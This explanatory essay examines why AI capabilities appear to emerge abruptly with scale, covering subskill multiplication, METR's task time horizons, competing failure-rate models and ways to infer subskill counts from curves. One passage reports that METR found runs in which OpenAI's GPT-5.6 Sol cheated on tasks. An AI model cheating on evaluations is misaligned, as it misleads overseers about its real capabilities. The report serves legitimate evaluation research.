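Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the researchers measured the right answer's probability relative to the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The probabilities of the wrong options also change as models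 grow, so a forecast has to predict those too. Using the Brier score hardly helped. A continuous score can smooth a curve without making it predictable, which qualifies the remedy proposed in 2023.

Thresholds on single questions don't explain why the average over a whole exam jumps, because the questions should cross their thresholds at different times. A subskill that all the questions share could make their success rates rise together. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives an example from MMLU, where a model has to know the material and answer in the required format to score. The researchers reset the last layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and retrained it on a mixture that was 10% MMLU material, repeating this 80 times. Some of the retrained models scored near 0% because they gave no valid answer, and the others scored 25% or more. The two clusters remained when the researchers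 measured loss instead of accuracy.

This makes MMLU a composite task whose questions all share a subskill that models learn late, at least for these small models. That subskill probably doesn't fully explain the older jumps, because the smaller Gopher and Chinchilla models scored about 25%, so they were choosing among the options rather than failing to answer.

### Jumps under continuous measures

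*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the 2023 result by stating that token probabilities follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales. That description is too general. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks well before accuracy did, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent where accuracy rose sharply, with a large bend for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. Scores that give partial credit also jumped at the same scale on three tasks with written answers.

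Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found abrupt changes in the probability of a single token. They followed small Pythia models through training, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied between seeds, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

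The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. Copying the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. The repetition task needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies, so even a one-token answer can depend on several parts. But these parts also changed abruptly, which smooth subskill curves can't account for. The experiment tracks single models during training, so it doesn't directly show what a curve across fully trained models would look like.

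Another objection is mathematical. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* proves that if each step follows a power law, the plot of ln(−ln P) for the whole task is straight or convex, so multiplying steps can't make growth accelerate. Yet on five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the measured plot was concave, which means growth did accelerate. The proof doesn't apply to logistic subskills, whose plots are already concave. But when the subskills are equal, whatever their shape, multiplying them only moves the plot up without changing its shape, so the acceleration has to come from the subskills. The researchers propose that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, and that one that improves faster takes over as models grow. They tested this only loosely, by fitting a curve with two circuits.

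### Whether partial credit is the right score

The dispute is partly about which score matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Wei replies that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else, and that any scheme of partial credit would be arbitrary. In a Windows on Theory post, Barak accepts that many jumps vanish under a different score, but makes an exception for tasks that require every step to succeed. His own research group had found gradual hidden progress behind an abrupt drop in error.

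Barak and Wei are right that an all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters. If a task needs every part, the late onset is a property of the task, and partial credit would measure something else. But the false zeros and the apparent jumps between distant models are artefacts of measurement. The arithmetic experiments show that smooth progress per token is enough to produce a curve like the published ones, but not that all the published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo state that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

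Neither argument settles whether jumps can be predicted. In the same Quanta Magazine article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the 2023 explanation can't be used to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match results. The later forecasts for HumanEval and GSM8K weaken the claim that such scores are unpredictable, but they relied on smaller models that already succeeded some of the time, so the objection still applies to tasks at which every existing model fails.

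### Predictions to check on a plot

If a jump comes from multiplying smoothly improving subskills, and not from a sudden change in one of them, a reader should find the following:

- On a larger test with open answers, some of the zeros become small positive scores that rise with compute.
- Partial credit starts to rise at smaller models than full credit does. If both take off at the same model, compounding is a poor explanation.
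- For a single model, accuracy plotted on a logarithmic scale falls in a roughly straight line as the number of equally hard parts grows.
- Tasks with 5, 10 and 20 equally hard parts reach 50% success at roughly even intervals of log-compute.
- Progress slows after the halfway point. With ten equal logistic or power-law subskills, going from 50% to 99.5% takes more than twice as much log-compute as going from 0.5% to 50%.
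- Questions with similar k and difficulty, plotted by themselves, give a steeper curve than the whole benchmark.
- Small models score at the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions. Scores well below it suggest trouble with the answer format.
- A new model trained with an intermediate amount of compute scores between its neighbours, and repeated runs at that size give similar scores. If the runs split into successes and failures, the jump has another cause.

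## Using task length as a stand-in for the number of subskills

Few benchmarks record how many subskills each task requires, but timing a person doing the task is fairly easy. Longer tasks generally involve more things that have to go right. If the number of subskills, k, rises in proportion to the time a person needs, timing data can show how success depends on k without anyone listing the subskills.

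### METR's time horizons

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself usually works several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

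In January, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks. It estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The calculations below use the 131-day doubling time.

Newer models' time horizons are hard to measure because the models succeed at most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got 11.3 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according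 to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth is still exponential for some abilities, but that models do worse at work that needs judgment than at coding.

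### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as the number of surviving atoms does in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length L and a model with horizon H,

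P = 2^(−L/H)

This is the product rule with k proportional to length. Cut the task into k steps that would each take a person u minutes, so that k = L/u. One step succeeds with probability p = 2^(−u/H), and the whole task with probability

p^k = 2^(−ku/H) = 2^(−L/H)

Dividing a task into smaller or larger steps doesn't change its overall success rate. For a model with a one-hour horizon, a one-hour task could be six ten-minute steps with a success rate of 89.1% each, or sixty one-minute steps at 98.85% each. In both cases, the model completes the task half the time.

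Doubling k squares the success rate, so a model that completes Monday's work half the time completes both Monday's and Tuesday's work only a quarter of the time. This is how Ord explains why a model that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

The formula also predicts the horizon at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Judging by eye, he found that exponential curves fitted the success rates of six models about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable constant instead of two. He called for a proper statistical test.

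### What steady doubling predicts

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days H = H₀ × 2^(t/D). Putting this into Ord's formula gives

P(t) = 2^(−(L/H₀) × 2^(−t/D))

Doubling L has the same effect as going back D days. Each doubling of task length therefore delays the success curve by one doubling time and leaves its shape unchanged, just as extra power-law subskills do on a log-compute axis. For a model family that starts with a five-hour horizon, success rates develop like this:

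| Task length | At the start | After 2 doublings | After 4 doublings | After 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 6% | 50% | 84% |

The model succeeds 10% of the time when the task is 3.32 times as long as the horizon, and 90% of the time when it is 0.152 times as long. Raising success on a given task from 10% to 90% therefore requires the horizon to grow 21.9-fold, or 4.45 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 19 months, whether the task is an hour or a year long. Going from 50% to 99% takes 6.1 doublings, compared with 2.7 for going from 1% to 50%.

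Any formula in which success depends only on the ratio of L to H produces the equal delays, even if the chance of failure isn't constant. METR's logistic curve is one such formula if all models share the same slope, and there is reasonable evidence that they do. In METR's first study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that logistic curves with one slope for all 26 models predicted tasks held out of the fit better than curves with a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures.

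### Does the risk fall as tasks get longer?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant chance of failure by fitting a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

P = 2^(−(L/H)^κ)

The shape parameter κ (kappa) is 1 if the risk per minute is constant. With κ below 1, each additional minute of a task adds less risk than the one before. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with the leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of 0.37 for people.

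These values make the predicted rise over time more gradual. For success to go from 10% to 90%, (L/H)^κ must still fall 21.9-fold, so L/H must fall by a factor of 21.9^(1/κ), which takes 4.45/κ doublings of the horizon. A lower κ also weakens the link between length and k. If all subskills are equally reliable, −ln P is proportional to k. In the Weibull formula it is also proportional to L^κ, so k is proportional to L^κ.

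| Shape parameter κ | Rise from 10% to 90%, in doublings | The same rise at 131 days per doubling | Success on a task four times the horizon | Increase in k if length grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 1.6 years | 6% | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 years | 9% | 7.9 times |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 years | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 0.37 | 12.0 | 4.3 years | 31% | 2.3 times |

The delay for each doubling of length remains one doubling time in every row.

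Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that he was persuaded because κ came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit than his own formula would not have been enough, since the extra parameter guarantees one. He puts κ close to 0.6 for most AI models and notes that it has changed little as they improved. Progress has come from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the risk by the same factor at all task lengths.

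However, the Weibull curve is not clearly better than METR's logistic. Hamilton found that it fitted better for seven models and worse for seven others, and an overall comparison slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle but diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates.

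METR's data contain one pass or fail for each attempt at a whole task, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. A κ below 1 therefore can't directly show that models recover from mistakes, or that a model is less likely to fail in later hours once it has survived the first. Nobody has measured the risk of failure in the first and the fifth hour of the same task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon on half of the tasks and a 16-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant risk per minute in each half. Its average success rate is 73% at one hour, 45% at four hours and 25% at sixteen. A single constant risk that gave 45% at four hours would give 82% at one hour and only 4% at sixteen. Ord's Forethought essay makes this point about people. Their curve pools workers of different ability, and they still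 succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant risk implied about 6%.

There are other, equally ordinary explanations, each of which makes k grow more slowly than length. Every task has instructions to understand, which adds about the same risk to a five-minute task as to a five-hour one. Long tasks may also contain more repetition or more alternative routes to the goal.

### Length as a difficulty rating

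A longer task also has more chances to contain one very hard step. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, builds an alternative on this idea. Give the task a number n_T, proportional to its length, and the model a number n_M, which represents its ability. Draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the model, all from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all,

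P = n_M / (n_M + n_T) = 1 / (1 + L/H)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of length, as METR assumes, with a slope of exactly 1. Hilton compared that prediction with METR's fits, in which the slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little under 1, and the slope for people was 0.56. He expects values somewhat below 1 because errors in the human times flatten the curve.

On tasks twice as long as the horizon, Hilton's formula gives a success rate of 33% and Ord's original one gives 25%. At eight times the horizon, the rates are 11% and 0.4%. Under Hilton's formula, raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90% takes 6.3 doublings of the horizon, because the odds must grow 81-fold. The rise is symmetrical, with half of the doublings on each side of 50%.

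Hilton's random draws are closer to the product rule than they seem. For any given highest number the model draws, it has the same chance of beating each of the task's numbers and must beat them all, so its success rate is the product of those chances. But a high draw improves every chance at once, and averaging over high and low draws turns the exponential decline into a logistic one.

The formula also works for a task with no parts. Bradley–Terry scores rate chess players in the same way, with the odds of A beating B equal to the ratio of their scores, and they don't require dividing a player's ability into subskills. Task length may likewise just be a rating of difficulty. If so, METR's curves are compatible with any value of k, including 1.

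In reply, Ord suggested modelling a task as a sequence of subtasks, each with its own success probability. His constant-risk formula is the special case where all subtasks are equally hard. At the other extreme, the outcome depends only on the hardest subtask. Hilton agrees that an ideal model would account for both more subtasks and harder ones, but doubts that the data could determine the extra constants. Hilton's formula leaves out failures on the easier subtasks, and Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors.

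### Subskills drawn from a pool

The product rule can also describe a model that never fails by chance. Suppose the model has 98% of the subskills in a large pool. Each task draws a random selection from the pool, and longer tasks draw more. A task that draws 10 subskills has an 82% chance of containing only ones the model has. With 34 subskills the chance is 50%, and with 100 it is 13%. Across many tasks, the success rate therefore falls exponentially with k, although the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. If training halves the share of subskills the model lacks to 1%, the model can do half of the tasks that draw 69 subskills.

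METR's results lie between this picture and Ord's. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs of the same model on the same task, and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. That share would be about 60% if success depended only on task length and each run were independent.

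The 4.45 doublings therefore describe an average over tasks of the same length, and success on any single task can rise much faster. In the pure pool picture, success on a task jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as the model acquires the last missing subskill. Averaging makes METR's curves more gradual, as it does benchmark scores, so we can't infer the width of a subskill curve from the width of METR's curves.

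### Counting steps directly

With an artificial task, researchers can set the number of steps themselves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the product rule for a model that gets each step right with probability p. If p is constant, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

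H_s = ln s / ln p

At a 50% success rate, a task can have about 7 steps if per-step accuracy p is 90%, 69 if it is 99% and 693 if it is 99.9%. Once steps are reliable, tiny gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks, so the horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate even as per-step improvements shrink.

To test how models carry out a long task, the researchers removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task repeats the same two operations, so k here is the number of chances to make an error, not the number of different abilities required.

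The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting the whole sequence right fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

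To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which points to difficulty with long inputs. This drop was smaller for larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and larger size did not reduce this additional drop. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the additional drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

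Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single steps.

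So risk rose with length for the models that didn't reason, while Hamilton's curves imply that each additional minute adds less risk. The two results are compatible because the experiments vary different things. Every step in the running total is equally hard, and one uncorrected error makes the final answer wrong. METR's longer tasks are different from its shorter ones and mixed in difficulty, and an agent can often notice and fix a bug. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success doesn't allow for self-correction.

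### From hours to a number of subskills

Even if k is exactly proportional to task length, only ratios of k between tasks can be inferred from METR's data. A ten-hour task would have five times as many subskills as a two-hour task, but the numbers could be 50 and 10 or 5,000 and 1,000, and Ord's formula would fit equally well. If k instead scales as length to the power κ, with κ = 0.6, the ratio is only 2.6.

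The ratio also varies along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between difficulty and log length with a flexible curve, which turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder than a 3-minute one, but a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. The prediction that each doubling of length brings the same delay therefore fails between 2 and 30 minutes, although it holds fairly well outside that range.

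Task length is an even poorer guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which METR found little correlation between how long a video-understanding task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A missing subskill can block a short task as well as a long one.

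METR also leaves out the tasks for which k would be easiest to count. It doesn't treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only if you know what was tried before. Because these steps depend on one another, multiplying separate success rates gives a rougher approximation.

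Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any one task. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This would shift a forecast of when models will manage a task of a given length by 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

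Finally, METR's doubling time measures how horizons grow over calendar time, while the success curves of composite tasks depend on compute. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, training compute grows about 1.8-fold in METR's doubling time of 131 days. If compute alone had lengthened the horizons, and k were proportional to task length, doubling k would require only 1.8 times as much compute. The power laws that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmarks implied that it would require between 6 and 200 times as much. Much of the difference probably comes from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which also lengthened horizons over the same years. METR's doubling time can therefore help predict when models will manage a longer task if all these trends continue, but the growth in compute over that time is far less than the task would require under a fixed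 training recipe.

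## Estimating the number of subskills from a measured curve

A researcher looking at a published chart often sees a sharp rise and wants to know how many subskills produced it. If the subskills are equally hard and one of them can be tested separately, no curve is needed. For a single model that succeeds at the subskill with probability p and at the whole task with probability P, the product rule gives

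k = ln P / ln p

Success rates of 74% on one subskill and 5% on the whole task suggest that the task requires ten subskills. Without a measured subskill success rate p, the researcher has to infer the number of subskills k from the shape of the curve, and very different values of k can produce nearly the same shape.

### The middle of the curve

Suppose success rises from 10% to 90% over 1.45 decades of compute, and the task requires equal logistic subskills. One subskill with a width of 0.33 decades would produce this rise, as would ten with a width of 0.45 each or a hundred with a width of 0.47 each.

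Knowing the width of the rise helps little in estimating the number of subskills. Going from five subskills to infinitely many shortens the rise by only 0.23s, or 7%, from 3.31s to 3.08s. On a test of 500 questions, sampling error alone would give the measured distance between a model scoring 10% and one scoring 90% a standard error of about 0.16s. A 7% error in s would completely hide the 0.23s difference.

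| Number of subskills (k) | Rise from 10% to 90%, in units of s | Rise from 50% to 90% divided by rise from 10% to 50% | Growth exponent at 0.001% success divided by exponent at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.31 | 1.42 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.49 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 1.56 | 15.7 |
| Limit | 3.08 | 1.57 | 16.6 |

*Values for equal logistic subskills.*

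The two ratios in the table don't depend on s. The lopsidedness of the middle of the curve can distinguish one subskill from five, but it can hardly distinguish five from a hundred. The growth exponents separate the values of k much better, but using them requires measuring a success rate of one in 100,000.

Both ratios also assume logistic subskills. Power-law subskills give ratios of 1.57 and 16.6 for every k, so a very lopsided curve could come from hundreds of logistic subskills or from a single power-law one. If the subskills follow a power law, then P = exp(−kA/C^a), and the data determine only a and the product kA. Ten subskills with A = 1 give the same curve as one subskill with A = 10, so more data on the whole task cannot distinguish them.

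The position of the curve carries more information about k than its steepness does. With equal logistic subskills and a delay d, solving the midpoint formula for k gives

k = ln 2 / ln(1 + e^(−d/s))

A delay of 1.2 decades and a width of 0.455 decades give k = 10. The estimate rises to 14 if the true width is 0.40 and falls to 8 if it is 0.50. This is usable, but it requires the midpoint and width of a single subskill's curve. Anyone with those measurements has already identified at least one subskill and could use the simpler formula with P and p.

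### The bottom of the curve

When every subskill still rarely succeeds, the composite task's success rate grows roughly as compute to the power k/s, which appears as a straight line with a slope of about k/s on a log-log plot. But a slope of 5 could mean five subskills with s = 1 or ten with s = 2, so the width s again has to be estimated from single-subskill data.

The straight part of the curve also occurs only at very low success rates. For the exponent to be within 10% of k/s, each subskill must succeed less than 10% of the time, which puts the success rate of the whole task below 10^(−k). That is less than one success in 100,000 attempts with five subskills, and less than one in ten billion with ten.

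A measured exponent is more useful as a lower limit on the number of subskills, k. If no subskill is narrower than s, the exponent can't exceed k/s, so k must be at least s times the exponent. The true number may be much larger, because subskills the model has already mastered add almost nothing to growth. If a task requires 50 subskills and the model has mastered 45, its exponent will be about the same as that of a task requiring only the other five.

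In 1954, the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll used the slopes of death-rate curves to estimate how many steps lead to cancer. They plotted death rates from many cancers against age, both on logarithmic scales, and found roughly straight lines with a slope of about six. They supposed that a cell becomes cancerous after k rare changes in a fixed order, each with a small, constant chance per year. The chance that all k have happened by age t then grows as t^k, and the rate of new cancers grows as t^(k−1), so a slope of six implied seven changes.

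Three years later, Armitage and Doll showed that two stages could also account for much of the pattern if cells with the first change multiply. Suppose such cells increase at a continuous rate of 12% a year, and each has the same small chance of the second change. The rate of new cancers at age t is then proportional to e^(0.12t) − 1. At age 50, its slope on the logarithmic plot is 6.0, the same as for seven changes without multiplying cells. The curve gets steeper with age, but real cancer rates don't follow a perfectly straight line either and often flatten in old age.

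In 2015, Cristian Tomasetti and colleagues compared groups of people with different mutation rates and concluded that lung and colorectal cancers require only three driver mutations, the kind that push a cell towards cancer. The original inference failed because it assumed that every stage adds one to the slope. The equivalent assumption for AI tasks is that every subskill adds 1/s, so a subskill that improves faster than its assumed curve will make k look too large.

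### Sampling until success

In 2023, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* introduced a way to measure the very low success rates needed for this inference. The researchers had a model answer the same question repeatedly, stopping after one or two correct answers, and estimated the success rate as the fraction of attempts that were correct. Hard questions could take up to 100,000 attempts, so the method could detect rates near 10⁻⁵ without a larger set of questions.

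These estimates are too high on average, because a lucky early success ends the count. For a question with a true success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7% if the researchers stop at the first success and 1.9% if they stop at the second. The forecasts still rely on comparable estimates, since the researchers used the same measure for small and large models. But the bias changes with the success rate, so it can distort the slopes needed to estimate k.

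The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success of the largest. At the planned 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model would use only about 2.6 times as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated over at least a thousandfold increase.

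The study's best-known result is the HumanEval forecast, which used a separate curve for each question and came within 0.05% of the largest model's success rate. The smaller models never solved some of the hard questions, so for those the researchers predicted the model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation they had found on easier questions. The 0.05% was partly luck, since the same approach had errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% in the other three comparisons.

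For HumanEval and the two other tasks in these forecasts, ln(−ln P) was nearly linear in log model size. This linearity made the forecasts possible, but it also means that k can't be estimated separately from the difficulty of each step.

### Curves that bend downward

The plot looked different for the eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns. In each, the model sees four examples of a rule and has to apply it again. On five tasks, the plot bent downward as models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape.

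The researchers rejected a multi-step explanation because multiplying power-law steps can't produce this bend. In terms of model size N,

−ln P = A₁/N^(a₁) + A₂/N^(a₂) + …

The steepness of the plot at any point is an average of the steps' exponents, weighted by each step's share of this sum at that point. As models grow, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest and count for less in the average, so the average never rises.

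For example, suppose a fast step has an exponent of 0.5 and contributes 9 to the sum, while a slow one has an exponent of 0.1 and contributes 1. The task succeeds 0.005% of the time, and the average exponent is 0.46. In a model 100 times as large, the contributions are 0.9 and 0.63, and the task succeeds 22% of the time. The average exponent falls to 0.34, so the plot flattens, which is the opposite of what the researchers measured.

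The plot for a single logistic subskill already bends downward, so these tasks may still require several steps. If the subskills are equal and logistic, however, a strong bend suggests a small k. Between 0.001% and 50% success, the plot for one such subskill becomes about 8 times as steep, while the plot for ten becomes only 1.6 times as steep. The plot bends less for ten because a larger k moves the measured range into the straighter part of the subskill curve.

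The researchers' own explanation was competition between circuits, which are groups of connected parts in a network that together carry out one computation. If each circuit follows its own power law and the model succeeds as often as the best circuit, the task's curve follows whichever circuit's straight line is lowest on the plot, and it bends downward when a faster-improving circuit becomes the best one.

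A smoothed formula with two circuits fitted the measurements better than one straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, so the better fit is weak evidence. The researchers call their validation superficial and say they don't know whether the mechanism is real. They fitted these curves after the fact and didn't test models with 10 billion parameters or more.

Averaging over questions could cause the same bend. While success is rare, the few easiest questions account for most of the successes, and a question whose success rate rises faster can overtake them, just as a circuit would. The researchers fitted only the average for these tasks, reasoning that each task tests one skill and its questions probably differ little in difficulty. This assumption matters because each task has 20 questions.

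If the circuit explanation is right, forecasts based on small models may be unreliable. A curve fitted to those models could describe a circuit that a stronger circuit will later replace, and the early measurements would not reveal this.

### Sharp rises without many subskills

Performance on even a single skill can rise abruptly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn parity problems. The network receives a string of 32 zeros and ones and a code that specifies which of five problems to solve. For each problem, the network must learn which three of the 32 positions matter and report whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Some problems appear much more often in training than others.

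The network learned each problem along an S-shaped curve with a long flat start. In the simplified model that Nam and colleagues solved exactly, a skill's strength is the product of two weights, one from each layer. Growth in either weight speeds up growth in the other, so learning accelerates until the skill is nearly complete. Once calibrated on one skill, the model predicted when the network would learn the others.

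This rise is very steep on a logarithmic axis. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 1.9 times as much training, or 0.29 decades. If it starts at a millionth, the same rise takes 1.4 times as much. Skill strength here is a correlation with the right answers, not a success rate, and real language tasks are much messier than parity problems. Still, someone who assumed a typical subskill width of half a decade would conclude from this curve that k is greater than 1, when it is actually 1.

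A threshold on loss can have the same effect. Suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, or about 11% per decade of compute, and a model solves a question once its loss drops below a critical value. If the critical value varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1%, success would rise from 10% to 90% in about 0.22 decades. The steepness would then reflect how similar the questions' critical values are, regardless of the number of subskills. Plotting success against loss would help identify such a threshold, since models with the same loss should have similar success rates even if they differ in size or amount of training data.

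A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice datasets and grouped the questions by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability a model gives the right option relative to the others. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then recovered, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until scores on easy questions began to rise again.

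One of the hard questions asks which direction heat doesn't flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned more of the physics but still misses the negation can do worse than random guessing.

Under the plain product rule, the composite success rate can't fall as compute grows if every subskill improves. A real decline therefore means that at least one subskill got worse or that the model learned a misleading shortcut.

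The sorting may cause some of the opposite trends, however. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted the scores of those same models. If larger models in this group became more confident without becoming more accurate, their scores would fall on questions sorted as hard and rise on questions sorted as easy. That wouldn't by itself explain why the trends later reverse. Wu and Lo also used the groups to forecast accuracy above the threshold by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions and averaging them. On three datasets, this predicted the rise better than a logistic curve fitted to the overall score, but they identified each threshold by eye from the full data.

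### Are harder benchmarks steeper?

If harder benchmarks simply require more subskills per question, their curves should be somewhat steeper, at least with logistic subskills. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a way to compare them, because it places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the fit and reports scores for 264 models. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

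score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Varying k can't explain this 2.6-fold difference in slope if the subskills are logistic and equally wide, because even an unlimited number of them makes the curve at most 1.47 times as steep as the curve for one subskill.

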